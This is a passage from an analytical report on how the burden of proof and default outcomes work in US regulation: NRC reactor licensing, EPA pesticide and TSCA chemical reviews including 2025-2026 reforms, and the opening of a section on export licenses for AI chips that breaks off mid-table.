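Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant bears the burden of proof unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. Opponents of a license have a smaller burden, since to get a hearing they have to identify a specific dispute, called a contention, and offer some support for it. In NRC hearings on spent fuel storage, whoever wants the hearing has to show that it is needed, but the applicant bears the "ultimate burden of proof (risk of non-persuasion)", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010).

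The applicant has to give "reasonable assurance" that the reactor will not endanger the public, and the Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Early drafts of SB 1047, a California AI bill, also used "reasonable assurance". Neither Congress nor the NRC has quantified either phrase. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that reasonable assurance does not mean proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the NRC has declined to equate it with 95% statistical confidence. In practice, applicants provide reasonable assurance mostly by complying with the NRC's detailed regulations, so the agency can make the standard much stricter or looser by rewriting those regulations without changing the phrase.

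In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection, the minimum standard, requires, but may consider it when requiring anything more. A regulator that follows this ruling leaves the benefit, B, out of the earlier threshold, B / (B + H), and so ignores the pollution from whatever power plant runs in the reactor's place.

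Once a plant has its license, part of the burden of proof moves to the regulator. If NRC staff want to require a safety improvement beyond what is needed for adequate protection, they generally have to show that it would make the plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost.

### From application to license, and two applicants

Traditionally, a company gets a construction permit and then an operating license. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined license covering both, and a designer can ask the NRC to certify a design in advance so that later applicants do not have to prove the same points again.

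On either route, the company files a safety analysis and an environmental report. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to "docket", or formally accept for review. They then question the applicant, often for years, and write their own safety and environmental evaluations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel, gives its opinion on safety. The Act requires a hearing before the NRC permits construction, even if nobody objects, and people with a stake in the outcome can request another. Inspectors monitor construction, and the company may not load fuel until the NRC is satisfied with the finished plant.

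NuScale Power applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor producing 50 megawatts per module. NRC staff accepted the application for review in March 2017 and finished the safety review in August 2020, roughly on schedule. The certification took effect in February 2023, more than six years after NuScale applied. The company says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labor on the application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. The dollar figure overstates the cost of the licensing rule, because much of the money paid for engineering and testing that a careful designer would have done anyway.

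The NRC certified the design but left three questions open, including whether the steam generator tubes would withstand oscillations in the water flow. Anyone who wanted to build the reactor would still have to answer them. This is a useful way to handle inconclusive evidence, because the proven parts of a design can go forward while the applicant keeps the burden of proof for the rest.

Oklo, a California company, applied in March 2020 to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora in Idaho. The NRC repeatedly asked for more information about the worst accident the reactor could have and about which components were important to safety. In January 2022 it denied the application, citing "significant information gaps", and left Oklo free to apply again. Oklo lost because it had not met its burden of production, not because the NRC had found Aurora dangerous.

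Aurora would have held far less radioactive material than a full-sized reactor, but it would also have produced far less electricity. If harm and benefit shrink in proportion, the amount of proof required stays the same. A better argument for asking less proof of small reactors is its cost, since a bill that is tolerable for a 1,000-megawatt plant could easily exceed the value of a 1.5-megawatt one.

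### A strict rule and a friendly regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which applied the 1954 Act until the NRC replaced it, had to both encourage private nuclear power and keep it safe. In 1956 a company applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental fast reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety committee reported that it had too little information to conclude that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway, reasoning that the company could supply the missing evidence before it applied to operate the plant.

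Labor unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. The majority pointed out that the AEC would have to make a full safety finding before the reactor ran, and that the company was building at its own financial risk. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Fermi 1 received an operating license in 1963, and some of its fuel melted in 1966. Nobody was hurt, and the accident doesn't show that Douglas was right about the pressure to approve. The case shows how an agency can keep the burden of proof on the applicant while letting the applicant postpone meeting it until refusal has become very expensive.

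A 1969 law required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, but the AEC shifted some of that work to its critics by telling its hearing boards to consider those effects only if somebody raised them. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for objectors. By then, emergency cooling water had failed to reach the model core in small-scale tests in Idaho, which raised doubts about the emergency cooling systems of ordinary reactors. The AEC adopted interim requirements and went on licensing. In 1974 Congress abolished the agency, giving regulation to the NRC and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

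Refusals remained very rare. In 1984 an NRC licensing board refused an operating license for the first time. It denied the license to the Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of contractors' work. An appeal board ordered further hearings, and Byron got its license.

License renewals show a similar pattern. The original licenses lasted 40 years, and since 2000 the NRC has renewed those of most American reactors without rejecting any application after a full safety review. Owners may have fixed problems or closed the plants that would have failed, much as packaging companies withdraw notifications that FDA is about to oppose. But the reviews may also have been lax. In 2007 the NRC's inspector general found passages in the staff's renewal reports that repeated the companies' applications almost word for word.

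Regulatory delay works against a new reactor, but it favors the applicant when a license is up for renewal. A company that applies at least five years before its license expires may keep the reactor running until the NRC decides. Indian Point 2, north of New York City, ran this way for five years past its original expiry date of September 2013. This rule is reasonable for a plant with a long operating record, since a shutdown would be costly and the NRC can still order one in an emergency.

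### Did the rule become too strict?

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that the NRC's approach to licensing has held back nuclear power. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order blames the agency for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harms of its caution, and for charging by the hour for its reviews.

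After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements on half-built plants, and changing a plant during construction is much more expensive than changing its design beforehand. Refusing reactors also does harm that regulators don't record in licensing hearings. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971, mainly by displacing coal.

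The number of reactors, though, is poor evidence about licensing. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973 and interest rates rose, so utilities were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licenses for 14 large reactors, but companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They abandoned two in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and never started building the other ten.

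Vogtle cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of around $14 billion, and came into service about seven years late. Nearly all the overrun came after the NRC had issued the license. The builders still needed regulatory approval for many design changes, but they had also begun with unfinished engineering and an inexperienced supply chain. For the earlier generation of plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs such as supervising labor caused over half the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. South Korea, which also requires licenses, reduced its construction costs over several decades.

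A group of utilities in Utah and neighboring states cancelled NuScale's first reactor project in November 2023 because the projected price of power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Faster licensing would probably not have prevented that increase. Licensing has added real costs, probably most heavily for small and unfamiliar designs, but it does not explain most of the collapse in American reactor construction.

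### New deadlines, same burden

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 and Trump's executive order of May 2025 both aim to speed up reactor licensing. They and the rules that followed have changed licensing deadlines much more than the burden of proof.

| Change | Burden of proof | Safety standard | Clock | Who decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act, July 2024 | Same | Same, under a broader mission | 25 months for some reactors | Same |
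| Executive Order 14300, May 2025 | Same | NRC to reconsider radiation limits | 18 months for a new reactor, 12 for continued operation | Smaller advisory committee |
| Mandatory hearings, May and June 2026 | Same | Fewer specific findings | Hearing near the start of the review | An NRC executive holds the hearing |
| Designs authorized by other departments, October 2026 | Same, but easier to meet | Same | Shorter review expected | NRC decides, using other departments' work |
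| Contested hearings, November 2026 | Same | Same | About 4 months for evidence, down from 9 or more | Same |
| Advisory committee, November 2026 | Same | Same | Shorter review expected | Committee considers fewer issues |

The ADVANCE Act's 25-month limit covers applications that reuse an approved design at or beside an existing reactor site. Congress also cut hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to regulate in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. Trump went further and directed the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety. This brings B back into consideration, but Congress left the "adequate protection" standard in the Atomic Energy Act, so an applicant that does not meet it still has no right to a license, however useful the reactor would be.

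Trump's deadlines apply to many more applications. The NRC may pause a deadline only when the applicant is at fault, and the order caps the fees it can collect for a review. If a review takes too long, the NRC would have to do some of the work unpaid. This puts pressure on the agency to settle doubts quickly, much as user fees do at FDA.

The order refers to deadlines for the "evaluation and approval" of licenses. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a rule proposed in March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission interprets this phrase to mean approval if its evaluation finds that the application meets the requirements, and rejects the reading that every application must succeed. Neither the Act nor the order makes approval automatic when time runs out, so the NRC can still refuse an incomplete application, as it did with Oklo's.

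The same proposal would have increased the burden on opponents of a license by requiring them to submit much more of their evidence, including sworn witness statements, before the NRC decided whether to hear them. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, supported faster hearings but objected to this requirement in *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden*. It asked that opponents make their full case only after the NRC had admitted their contention. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the agency dropped the requirement from the final rule, which took effect on December 3.

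Hearings will now normally begin as soon as the NRC admits a contention, without waiting for its staff to finish their review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the rule "preserves public participation". Challengers keep the same right to a hearing but have less time to prepare. The rule may save only a modest amount of time overall, because the NRC estimates that only about 15 proceedings a year attract a hearing request and about a third of those go on to hear evidence.

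The mandatory hearing, which takes place even if nobody objects, has changed more. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the NRC decided the Act does not require detailed findings at these hearings and rescinded regulations that required specific environmental findings. The commissioners used to question the staff near the end of a review. *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* reports that, under the June policy, the hearing comes about 30 days after docketing and the agency's executive director for operations takes charge of it. The staff have not reached any safety conclusions by then, so the hearing cannot test them.

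### Other departments and other advisers

The Energy and Defense Departments can authorize some reactors of their own without an NRC license. Trump wanted the NRC to give designs they had tested a quicker route to commercial use by looking "solely" at risks arising from the new application. Taken literally, that would make the department that tested a design the final judge of much of its safety. The Energy Department also has the job of promoting nuclear power, as the AEC did.

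The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, published on October 26, is more cautious. It lets an applicant cite an earlier authorization as evidence, but the applicant must explain how it satisfies the NRC's own requirements and address any differences in design, site or hazards. This makes the burden of production easier to meet without changing the burden of persuasion. The amount of scrutiny will depend on whether NRC staff reexamine the Department of Energy's work or accept it without checking.

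Outside scrutiny is shrinking at the same time. A rule that the NRC announced on November 12 concentrates the safety committee's reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). That makes sense for the tenth copy of a familiar reactor, provided someone can tell in advance which issues are significant. The commissioners are also less independent. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Because the "reasonable assurance" standard leaves so much room for judgment, changing who applies it can matter as much as changing its text.

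The proposals most likely to change the standard itself are not yet final. Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size, on the grounds that this model lacks a sound scientific basis. A National Academies committee had reviewed the evidence and endorsed the model in 2006. The NRC proposed new radiation rules in July 2026. In May, it had proposed separate licensing rules for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks, which might have suited a design like Aurora. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows final versions of both due in early 2027.

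Trump had given the NRC until late November 2026 to finish the whole revision. When it missed that deadline, the old rules stayed in force. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule* (2026) describes how the NRC set the opposite default for several other regulations, which will expire automatically on January 8, 2027 under a conditional "sunset" rule that Trump required in another order. If the agency does not act on those regulations, companies will no longer have to follow them.

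Licensing has become faster. Power Magazine reports that in the year after the order, the NRC renewed 18 operating licenses, completed one of those reviews in under 12 months, and approved the restart of the closed Palisades reactor in Michigan. In March 2026 it issued a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, after a safety review that took 18 months instead of the planned 27. Nieh called the order "the catalyst", but some of the improvement came earlier. The NRC approved a larger version of NuScale's reactor six days after Trump signed the order, following a review of less than two years. It will be hard to measure whether the faster reviews are less careful, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that even a large increase in risk could go unnoticed for decades.

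## Pesticides and industrial chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether companies may sell pesticides and make new industrial chemicals. From 1976 to 2016 the two systems had opposite defaults. A pesticide stayed off the market until EPA registered it, but a company could start making a new industrial chemical 90 days after notifying EPA unless the agency intervened. The same substance could fall under either default, because American law defines a pesticide by its intended use. Congress reversed the default for industrial chemicals in 2016, and the industry is now trying to loosen the new rule. Pesticide makers have had less need to change the pesticide law because it already contains several ways around its default.

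### Registration under protest

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 (FIFRA) required companies to register pesticides with the Department of Agriculture before selling them across state lines. The department could object to a product but could not refuse to register it. A company that disagreed could get a "registration under protest" and sell the pesticide anyway (Fisher, Winik and colleagues, *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, 1994). To stop the sales, officials had to go to court and prove a violation, much as they did with medicines under the 1906 Act.

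Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* drew public attention to the dangers of pesticides in 1962. Congress then abolished registration under protest through *Public Law 88-305* (1964). The law required the department to refuse a product if its maker would not make the necessary corrections, and it immediately ended all existing registrations of this kind.

Removing a pesticide with an ordinary registration was still slow. The company could object to a cancellation within 30 days, ask for a review by a committee of scientists, and then demand a public hearing. The time limits for these steps added up to as much as 13 months, not counting the hearing. Sales continued throughout unless the department found an "imminent hazard to the public" and suspended the registration.

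The department could also decline to start the process. When five environmental groups asked it to cancel and suspend the insecticide DDT, it moved to cancel four uses, invited comments on the rest, and did nothing about suspension. It then argued that it had made no decision that the groups could challenge. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument, holding that an agency cannot escape review by "casting its decisions in the form of inaction" (Large, 1973, *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*). In a second ruling, the court held that a substantial question about a pesticide's safety was enough to require cancellation notices, which moved the burden of proof to the manufacturers. EPA, which had taken over pesticide regulation in 1970, announced its ban on DDT in June 1972.

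### Unreasonable adverse effects

Later that year Congress told EPA not to register a pesticide that would cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The statute defines these as unreasonable risks to people or the environment, taking into account the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. EPA therefore has to weigh a pesticide's benefits, unlike the NRC when it decides what adequate protection requires. A weedkiller that saves farmers a lot of money may lawfully carry more risk than one that saves them little. In 1975 Congress also required EPA to consider the effect on agriculture before moving to cancel a pesticide.

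Congress later set a stricter standard for pesticide residues in food. Since 1996 EPA has had to find "a reasonable certainty" that the residues will do no harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Law*, and benefits to farmers can hardly ever justify an exception.

Unusually, a pesticide company keeps the burden of persuasion even when EPA tries to cancel its registration. Under the agency's hearing rules, EPA presents its evidence first, and the company must then show that the product still meets the standard. Federal judges accepted this in the 1970s because they read the 1964 reform as placing the burden on the company permanently.

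The company's burden matters only if EPA starts a hearing or otherwise reopens its decision. In 2007 two environmental groups asked the agency to end the use of the insecticide chlorpyrifos on food, citing evidence that it harmed children's brain development. EPA refused in 2017, saying the science was unresolved. A federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in 2021 that EPA had reversed the default, because the agency cannot be reasonably certain that a pesticide is safe while the science is unresolved. EPA then ended all food uses, but in 2023 another appeals court overturned that decision because the agency had not properly considered keeping a few of them. Farmers could keep spraying chlorpyrifos for 14 years after the petition, even though EPA had not established its safety to the required standard.

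Older pesticides had the same advantage. In 1972 Congress gave EPA four years to review every pesticide already on the market under the new rules. The agency made little progress, so Congress dropped the deadline in 1978 and set a nine-year schedule in 1988. EPA finished the review in 2008. Until then, an old product generally stayed on sale while awaiting review, but a new competitor had to meet the modern standard before it could be sold.

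### Conditional registration

Congress created conditional registration in 1978, partly because a company selling a near copy of an old pesticide would otherwise have had to supply studies that EPA had not yet demanded from the original maker. The law lets EPA register near copies and new uses of existing pesticides before all the data are in. EPA can also conditionally register a new active ingredient if the company has not had time to complete a required study, but it must find that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable adverse effects and is in the public interest.

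In March 2013, after a two-year investigation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, reported that EPA had used conditional registration for 65% of 16,000 pesticides, although Congress had intended it to be rare (NRDC 2013). NRDC's *Superficial Safeguards* reports that some of these products reached the market without a full set of toxicity tests. EWG, another environmental group, said that EPA had admitted misusing the category in more than 90% of cases (EWG 2013).

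The 65% figure is a poor measure of how many pesticides lacked safety data. GAO's *Pesticides*, an audit published later that year, found that the true number of conditional registrations was unclear. EPA's database could not change a product's status once the company had supplied everything required, so finished cases still counted as conditional. Staff had also recorded registrations as conditional when they required only a change to the label, which is not a legal ground for conditional registration. Much of the misuse that the advocates reported may therefore have been ordinary decisions recorded in the wrong category.

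Errors in EPA's records made it hard for the agency to know which companies still owed it studies. *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013) reports that GAO first criticised the records in 1986. EPA replied that its own review had found no effect on safety. In 2014 it published a list of conditionally registered active ingredients with the studies due for each, and reported that the "vast majority" of companies had submitted them. That is good evidence that companies usually kept their promises, though it came from the agency whose record-keeping was in question.

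A company can also deliver the study it promised without resolving the question the study was meant to answer. In 2003 EPA conditionally registered clothianidin, an insecticide used to coat seeds, and asked for a field study on honeybees. The manufacturer, Bayer, submitted one in 2007, and EPA accepted it. In 2010 agency scientists decided that the study was too flawed to meet the requirement. By then farmers were planting treated corn seed across the Midwest.

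In 2008 EPA set a stronger condition for flubendiamide, another Bayer insecticide. Bayer agreed to request cancellation if later studies led EPA to conclude that the product caused unreasonable harm to the environment. EPA reached that conclusion in early 2016 because of the danger to small animals in streams, but Bayer refused to make the request. EPA cancelled the product by the end of July. The hearing took months instead of years because the main issue was whether Bayer had broken the condition, rather than whether flubendiamide was safe. EPA had the power to decide an unclear case against the company only because it had insisted on the agreement before the first sale.

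### Emergency exemptions

A state or federal agency can ask EPA to permit an unregistered use of a pesticide in an emergency. Fisher and colleagues list four kinds of exemption. Three deal with public health, newly arrived pests, and crises that leave no time for an application. The fourth, the "specific" exemption, can cover an ordinary farm problem, because one of its grounds is averting "a significant economic loss".

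Under the crisis exemption, a state can allow the use immediately for up to 15 days. If the state applies for a longer exemption within that time, the use can continue by default until EPA decides. This is sensible when an infestation could destroy a crop within weeks, but less so for the emergencies that recur every year.

The insecticide sulfoxaflor shows how exemptions can replace a registration. In January 2013 EPA proposed a conditional registration because it lacked adequate studies on bees. A few months later it registered sulfoxaflor unconditionally, at lower doses, without the missing studies. A federal appeals court overturned the registration in 2015 for that reason. EPA then granted states emergency exemptions for use on cotton and sorghum, in many cases year after year, until it registered those uses again in 2019. Growers did face losses from insects that older products no longer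 controlled well. But an exemption requires much less evidence than a registration, and repeated exemptions give a company less reason to produce that evidence quickly.

### Dicamba

Dicamba is an old weedkiller that also kills ordinary soybeans. Monsanto, which Bayer later bought, developed cotton and soybeans that tolerate it, so that farmers could spray it over growing crops in summer. Dicamba evaporates easily in warm weather and can drift onto neighbouring fields. In November 2016, EPA approved the new use for two years. Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, estimated that drift damaged about 3.6 million acres of soybeans in the first season.

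EPA renewed its approval of dicamba in 2018 with more restrictions. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, a federal appeals court overturned that approval in June 2020 because the agency had failed to show that this use of dicamba would not cause unreasonable adverse effects. The judges also faulted EPA for ignoring that dicamba's success had led some farmers to buy resistant seed only to protect their crops from neighbours' spray. Sales therefore overstated how much farmers valued dicamba.

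By June, farmers had already planted that seed. EPA let them use up existing stocks until the end of July, and in October it reapproved dicamba for five years. In February 2024 a federal judge in Arizona overturned that approval because EPA had skipped a required round of public comment, and EPA again let farmers use existing stocks. So farmers sprayed dicamba over their crops every season from 2017 to 2024, although courts had struck down two of the approvals, and went without it in 2025.

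On February 6, 2026, EPA approved dicamba again, for two growing seasons. EPA (2026) said that the decision "responds directly to the strong advocacy of America's cotton and soybean farmers" and that the protections were the strongest in its history. The law does make farmers' needs relevant. The new label limits dicamba to one pound per acre a year, half the previous maximum. But it also drops the June cutoff date in earlier approvals, according to the National Family Farm Coalition's *Trump EPA Sued for Reapproving Dicamba* (2026), which calls the new terms in many ways more permissive. A lower dose reduces how much dicamba can drift, while spraying in hotter weather increases the share that does. The net effect on drift is an empirical question that can't be settled by EPA's description of its rules as the strongest ever.

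Two weeks later, farm and conservation groups asked a court to overturn EPA's approval, and the American Soybean Association (2026) brought a legal challenge against some of the conditions as too strict.

Short approvals ought to help EPA when it is uncertain about a product. An ordinary registration continues unless EPA goes through the cancellation process, whereas dicamba's expires unless the agency renews it, so the company has to make its case again every few years. But each renewal has come after seed companies and farmers had invested in the product, which puts the same pressure on EPA that Justice Douglas described in the Fermi 1 case.

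In June 2026, the Supreme Court blocked thousands of state lawsuits that accused Monsanto of failing to warn users that its weedkiller Roundup causes cancer, because EPA had approved a label without that warning (Roll Call, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning*, 2026). The ruling makes EPA's initial judgment more important, since such lawsuits had given companies a reason to warn about risks that the regulator had missed or considered unproven. Hickman (2026), in *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups*, describes the ruling as one of a series of industry successes that also includes dicamba's return.

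### The testing trap

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers chemicals, such as solvents, dyes and flame retardants, that fall outside more specific laws. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay in use without review. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before starting production of a new chemical. EPA could extend the review by up to 90 days, but if it did nothing, the company could go ahead. This was a notification system, like the rule for new supplement ingredients.

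The company had to describe the chemical, its planned uses and the expected volume, and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to run tests. GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. EPA's scientists usually estimated a chemical's danger by comparing its structure with those of similar substances.

Congress stated in the Act that manufacturers should be responsible for producing data. But to order testing, EPA first had to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that it would reach people or the environment in substantial quantities. If exposure was low or unknown, the agency needed evidence of risk before it could demand the tests that would provide it. It also had to write a separate regulation for each testing requirement, which could take years. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of the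 62,000 older chemicals.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 new chemicals are dangerous, and that EPA's comparison of chemical structures raises suspicion about 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. EPA then has grounds to demand tests for 125 chemicals, of which 30 are dangerous. The other 875 go into production untested, and 20 of them, about 2.3%, are dangerous. If a dangerous chemical does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good, releasing the untested chemicals is right as long as fewer than 10% are dangerous, so EPA should release them. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%, and EPA should want more evidence but has no power to get it. Requiring EPA to have grounds for suspicion before it can demand tests therefore does the most damage when screening is unreliable and the possible harm is large.

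By 2005, EPA's reviews under the old system had led to some action to reduce risk, including voluntary withdrawals, for more than 3,500 of about 32,000 new chemicals. A company that expected EPA to object could agree to limits or abandon its plans, much as food packaging companies do. The other chemicals may have seen no action because EPA found little risk, or only because it had too little information to object.

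Removing an existing chemical was harder still. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, already one of the best-documented causes of cancer, and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, holding that the agency had not shown that a less burdensome measure would be inadequate. After that, EPA largely stopped trying to ban older chemicals under the Act until Congress amended it.

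### The 2016 reversal

The chemical industry supported the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act in 2016, when public confidence in the old law was low and several states had begun to write their own rules. The act kept the 90-day review but required EPA to reach a decision on every new chemical.

| EPA's conclusion | 1976 law | 2016 law |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | EPA could restrict it | EPA must restrict or ban it |
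| It may present such a risk, or the information is insufficient | Company could start unless EPA issued an order | EPA must issue an order, and the company has to follow its terms |
| It is not likely to present such a risk | Company could start | Company may start |
| None by the deadline | Company could start | Company must wait, but gets its fee back |

The second row matters most in practice. If the evidence is inconclusive, EPA can allow production with limits on volume, releases or uses instead of keeping the chemical off the market, and require tests once the company reaches a certain output. This gives the agency a middle option between approval and denial, the two outcomes of a simple licensing rule, and lets companies sell the chemical while they collect evidence.

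Congress also removed most of the testing trap by letting EPA order tests when it needs them to review a new chemical. And it told the agency to ignore costs and other factors unrelated to risk when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA has to weigh a new pesticide's benefits when it judges the risk, but it can now consider a new industrial chemical's benefits only later, for example when choosing among restrictions.

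The new default still left EPA a lot of discretion. During Trump's first term, the agency cleared some chemicals as "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk by judging only the uses the company planned. It dealt with other foreseeable uses in a separate rule that required the company to notify EPA before starting them. In March 2021, EPA announced that it would stop doing this and would no longer assume that workers always have and use protective equipment. Neither change needed a new statute, yet each could determine whether EPA cleared a chemical or restricted it by order.

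A version of the 1976 default also survived for chemicals made in small quantities. A manufacturer planning to produce no more than 10,000 kilograms a year could apply for an exemption and begin production after 30 days if EPA had not objected. Companies used this route for hundreds of PFAS. EPA began requiring express approval only under a December 2024 rule, which also excluded PFAS from the exemption.

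### Late reviews

The backlog grew quickly after the law changed. By January 2017 EPA had about 600 new chemicals under review, roughly twice its normal load. In August it announced that it had eliminated the excess, but delays returned. GAO reported in 2023 that since 2017 EPA had usually completed fewer than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days. In May 2025 the agency said that reviews of more than 500 new chemicals were overdue, and it assigned more scientists to the work.

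Manufacturers regard these figures as evidence that the 2016 law has failed. According to Manufacturing Dive, they complain that late reviews hurt their businesses, EPA's guidance is inconsistent, and its risk findings lack a scientific basis. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, told a hearing in March 2026 that companies were delaying or abandoning safer alternatives in the United States and investing in Europe and China. The argument about safer alternatives is serious because customers who cannot get a new solvent will often keep using an old one that entered the market without review, so delay harms health as well as costing money.

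Comparing the new review times with the old ones is misleading, though, because under the 1976 law EPA could meet its deadline by doing nothing. Before 2016 it made formal risk decisions on only about a fifth of new chemicals. It then had to make them for every new chemical, at first with little extra money. EPA staff have also blamed companies for sending new information midway through a review, which can force the agency to repeat its assessment. The delays show that Congress gave EPA far more work than it could finish on time, but they don't measure the value of the additional reviews.

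Pressure to clear the backlog may have affected the reviews. In 2021 several EPA scientists said publicly that managers had pushed them to play down the hazards of new chemicals and had altered their assessments. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2024 that managers had retaliated against three scientists who raised such concerns. Chemicals no longer enter the market automatically when the EPA misses a deadline, but missed deadlines still give managers a reason to favour quick approval.

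### Attempts to loosen the 2016 law

EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical companies under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and the industry saw the renewal as a chance to change the rest of the law. The House and Senate held five hearings starting in 2025, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026*, and Republicans in each chamber published a draft bill. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* explains that the House draft covers new and existing chemicals, while the Senate draft concentrates on new ones.

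Borst (2026) reports in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* that the House version would make it harder for EPA to take extra time over a review. It would also change the standard of proof. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), EPA could find that a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk only if it is also "more likely than not such unreasonable risk will occur". If that means that harm itself must be more likely than not, EPA could not make this finding for a chemical with a one-in-three chance of causing serious harm, however small the chemical's benefit.

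The Senate draft would lower the burden on companies in several places. One change would replace the requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with a requirement that it is not likely to, according to *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (The New Lede, 2026). Richard Engler, a chemist who spoke for an industry coalition, told senators that "not all hazards present actual risk". His *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026) identifies an ambiguity in the present law. EPA must clear a chemical that is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk and restrict one that "may" present one, and a chemical with a 10% chance of presenting such a risk fits both descriptions. EPA has tended to restrict chemicals in that overlap, and the industry wants it to clear more of them.

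The American Chemistry Council, the main trade association, wants to return from what it calls a "speculative, opaque" system to the "risk-based, science-driven system" it believes Congress intended. Environmental groups called the Senate draft "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the law, warning of harm to children (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). The ambiguity needs fixing, but Congress could define "not likely" as a probability well below 50%, which would give companies a clearer rule without requiring EPA to show that harm is probable.

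E&E News' *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering* reports that many senators on the committee thought the draft still needed work. By the middle of the year, nobody had formally introduced either draft. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make more substantive changes.

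The fees pay for about a quarter of EPA's new chemicals program, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act*. Losing them would probably lengthen the queue of chemicals waiting for a decision. Under the 1976 law, the same shortfall would have let more chemicals into production with little or no review.

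## Export licenses for weapons technology and AI chips

The default in American export control depends on the good. Most goods can leave the country without a license. For the rest, the government announces in advance how likely it is to grant one, from almost always to almost never. Officials can therefore loosen a control without a new law and still require a license. The Commerce Department did this for some AI chips in January 2026, and by the end of May it had approved the sale of almost 880,000 of them to Chinese companies.

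### Four review policies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department licenses most weapons. Whether an item needs a BIS license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An office printer, for example, can go to most countries without a license but may need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and institutions.

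BIS reviews each application under one of four policies:

| Review policy | Who has to change the officials' minds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of approval | An agency that objects | Many security-controlled goods for friendly countries |
| Case-by-case review | Nobody in particular; officials weigh the evidence | Nvidia's H200 chip for China since January 2026 |
| Presumption of denial | The exporter | Nvidia's newer chips for China |
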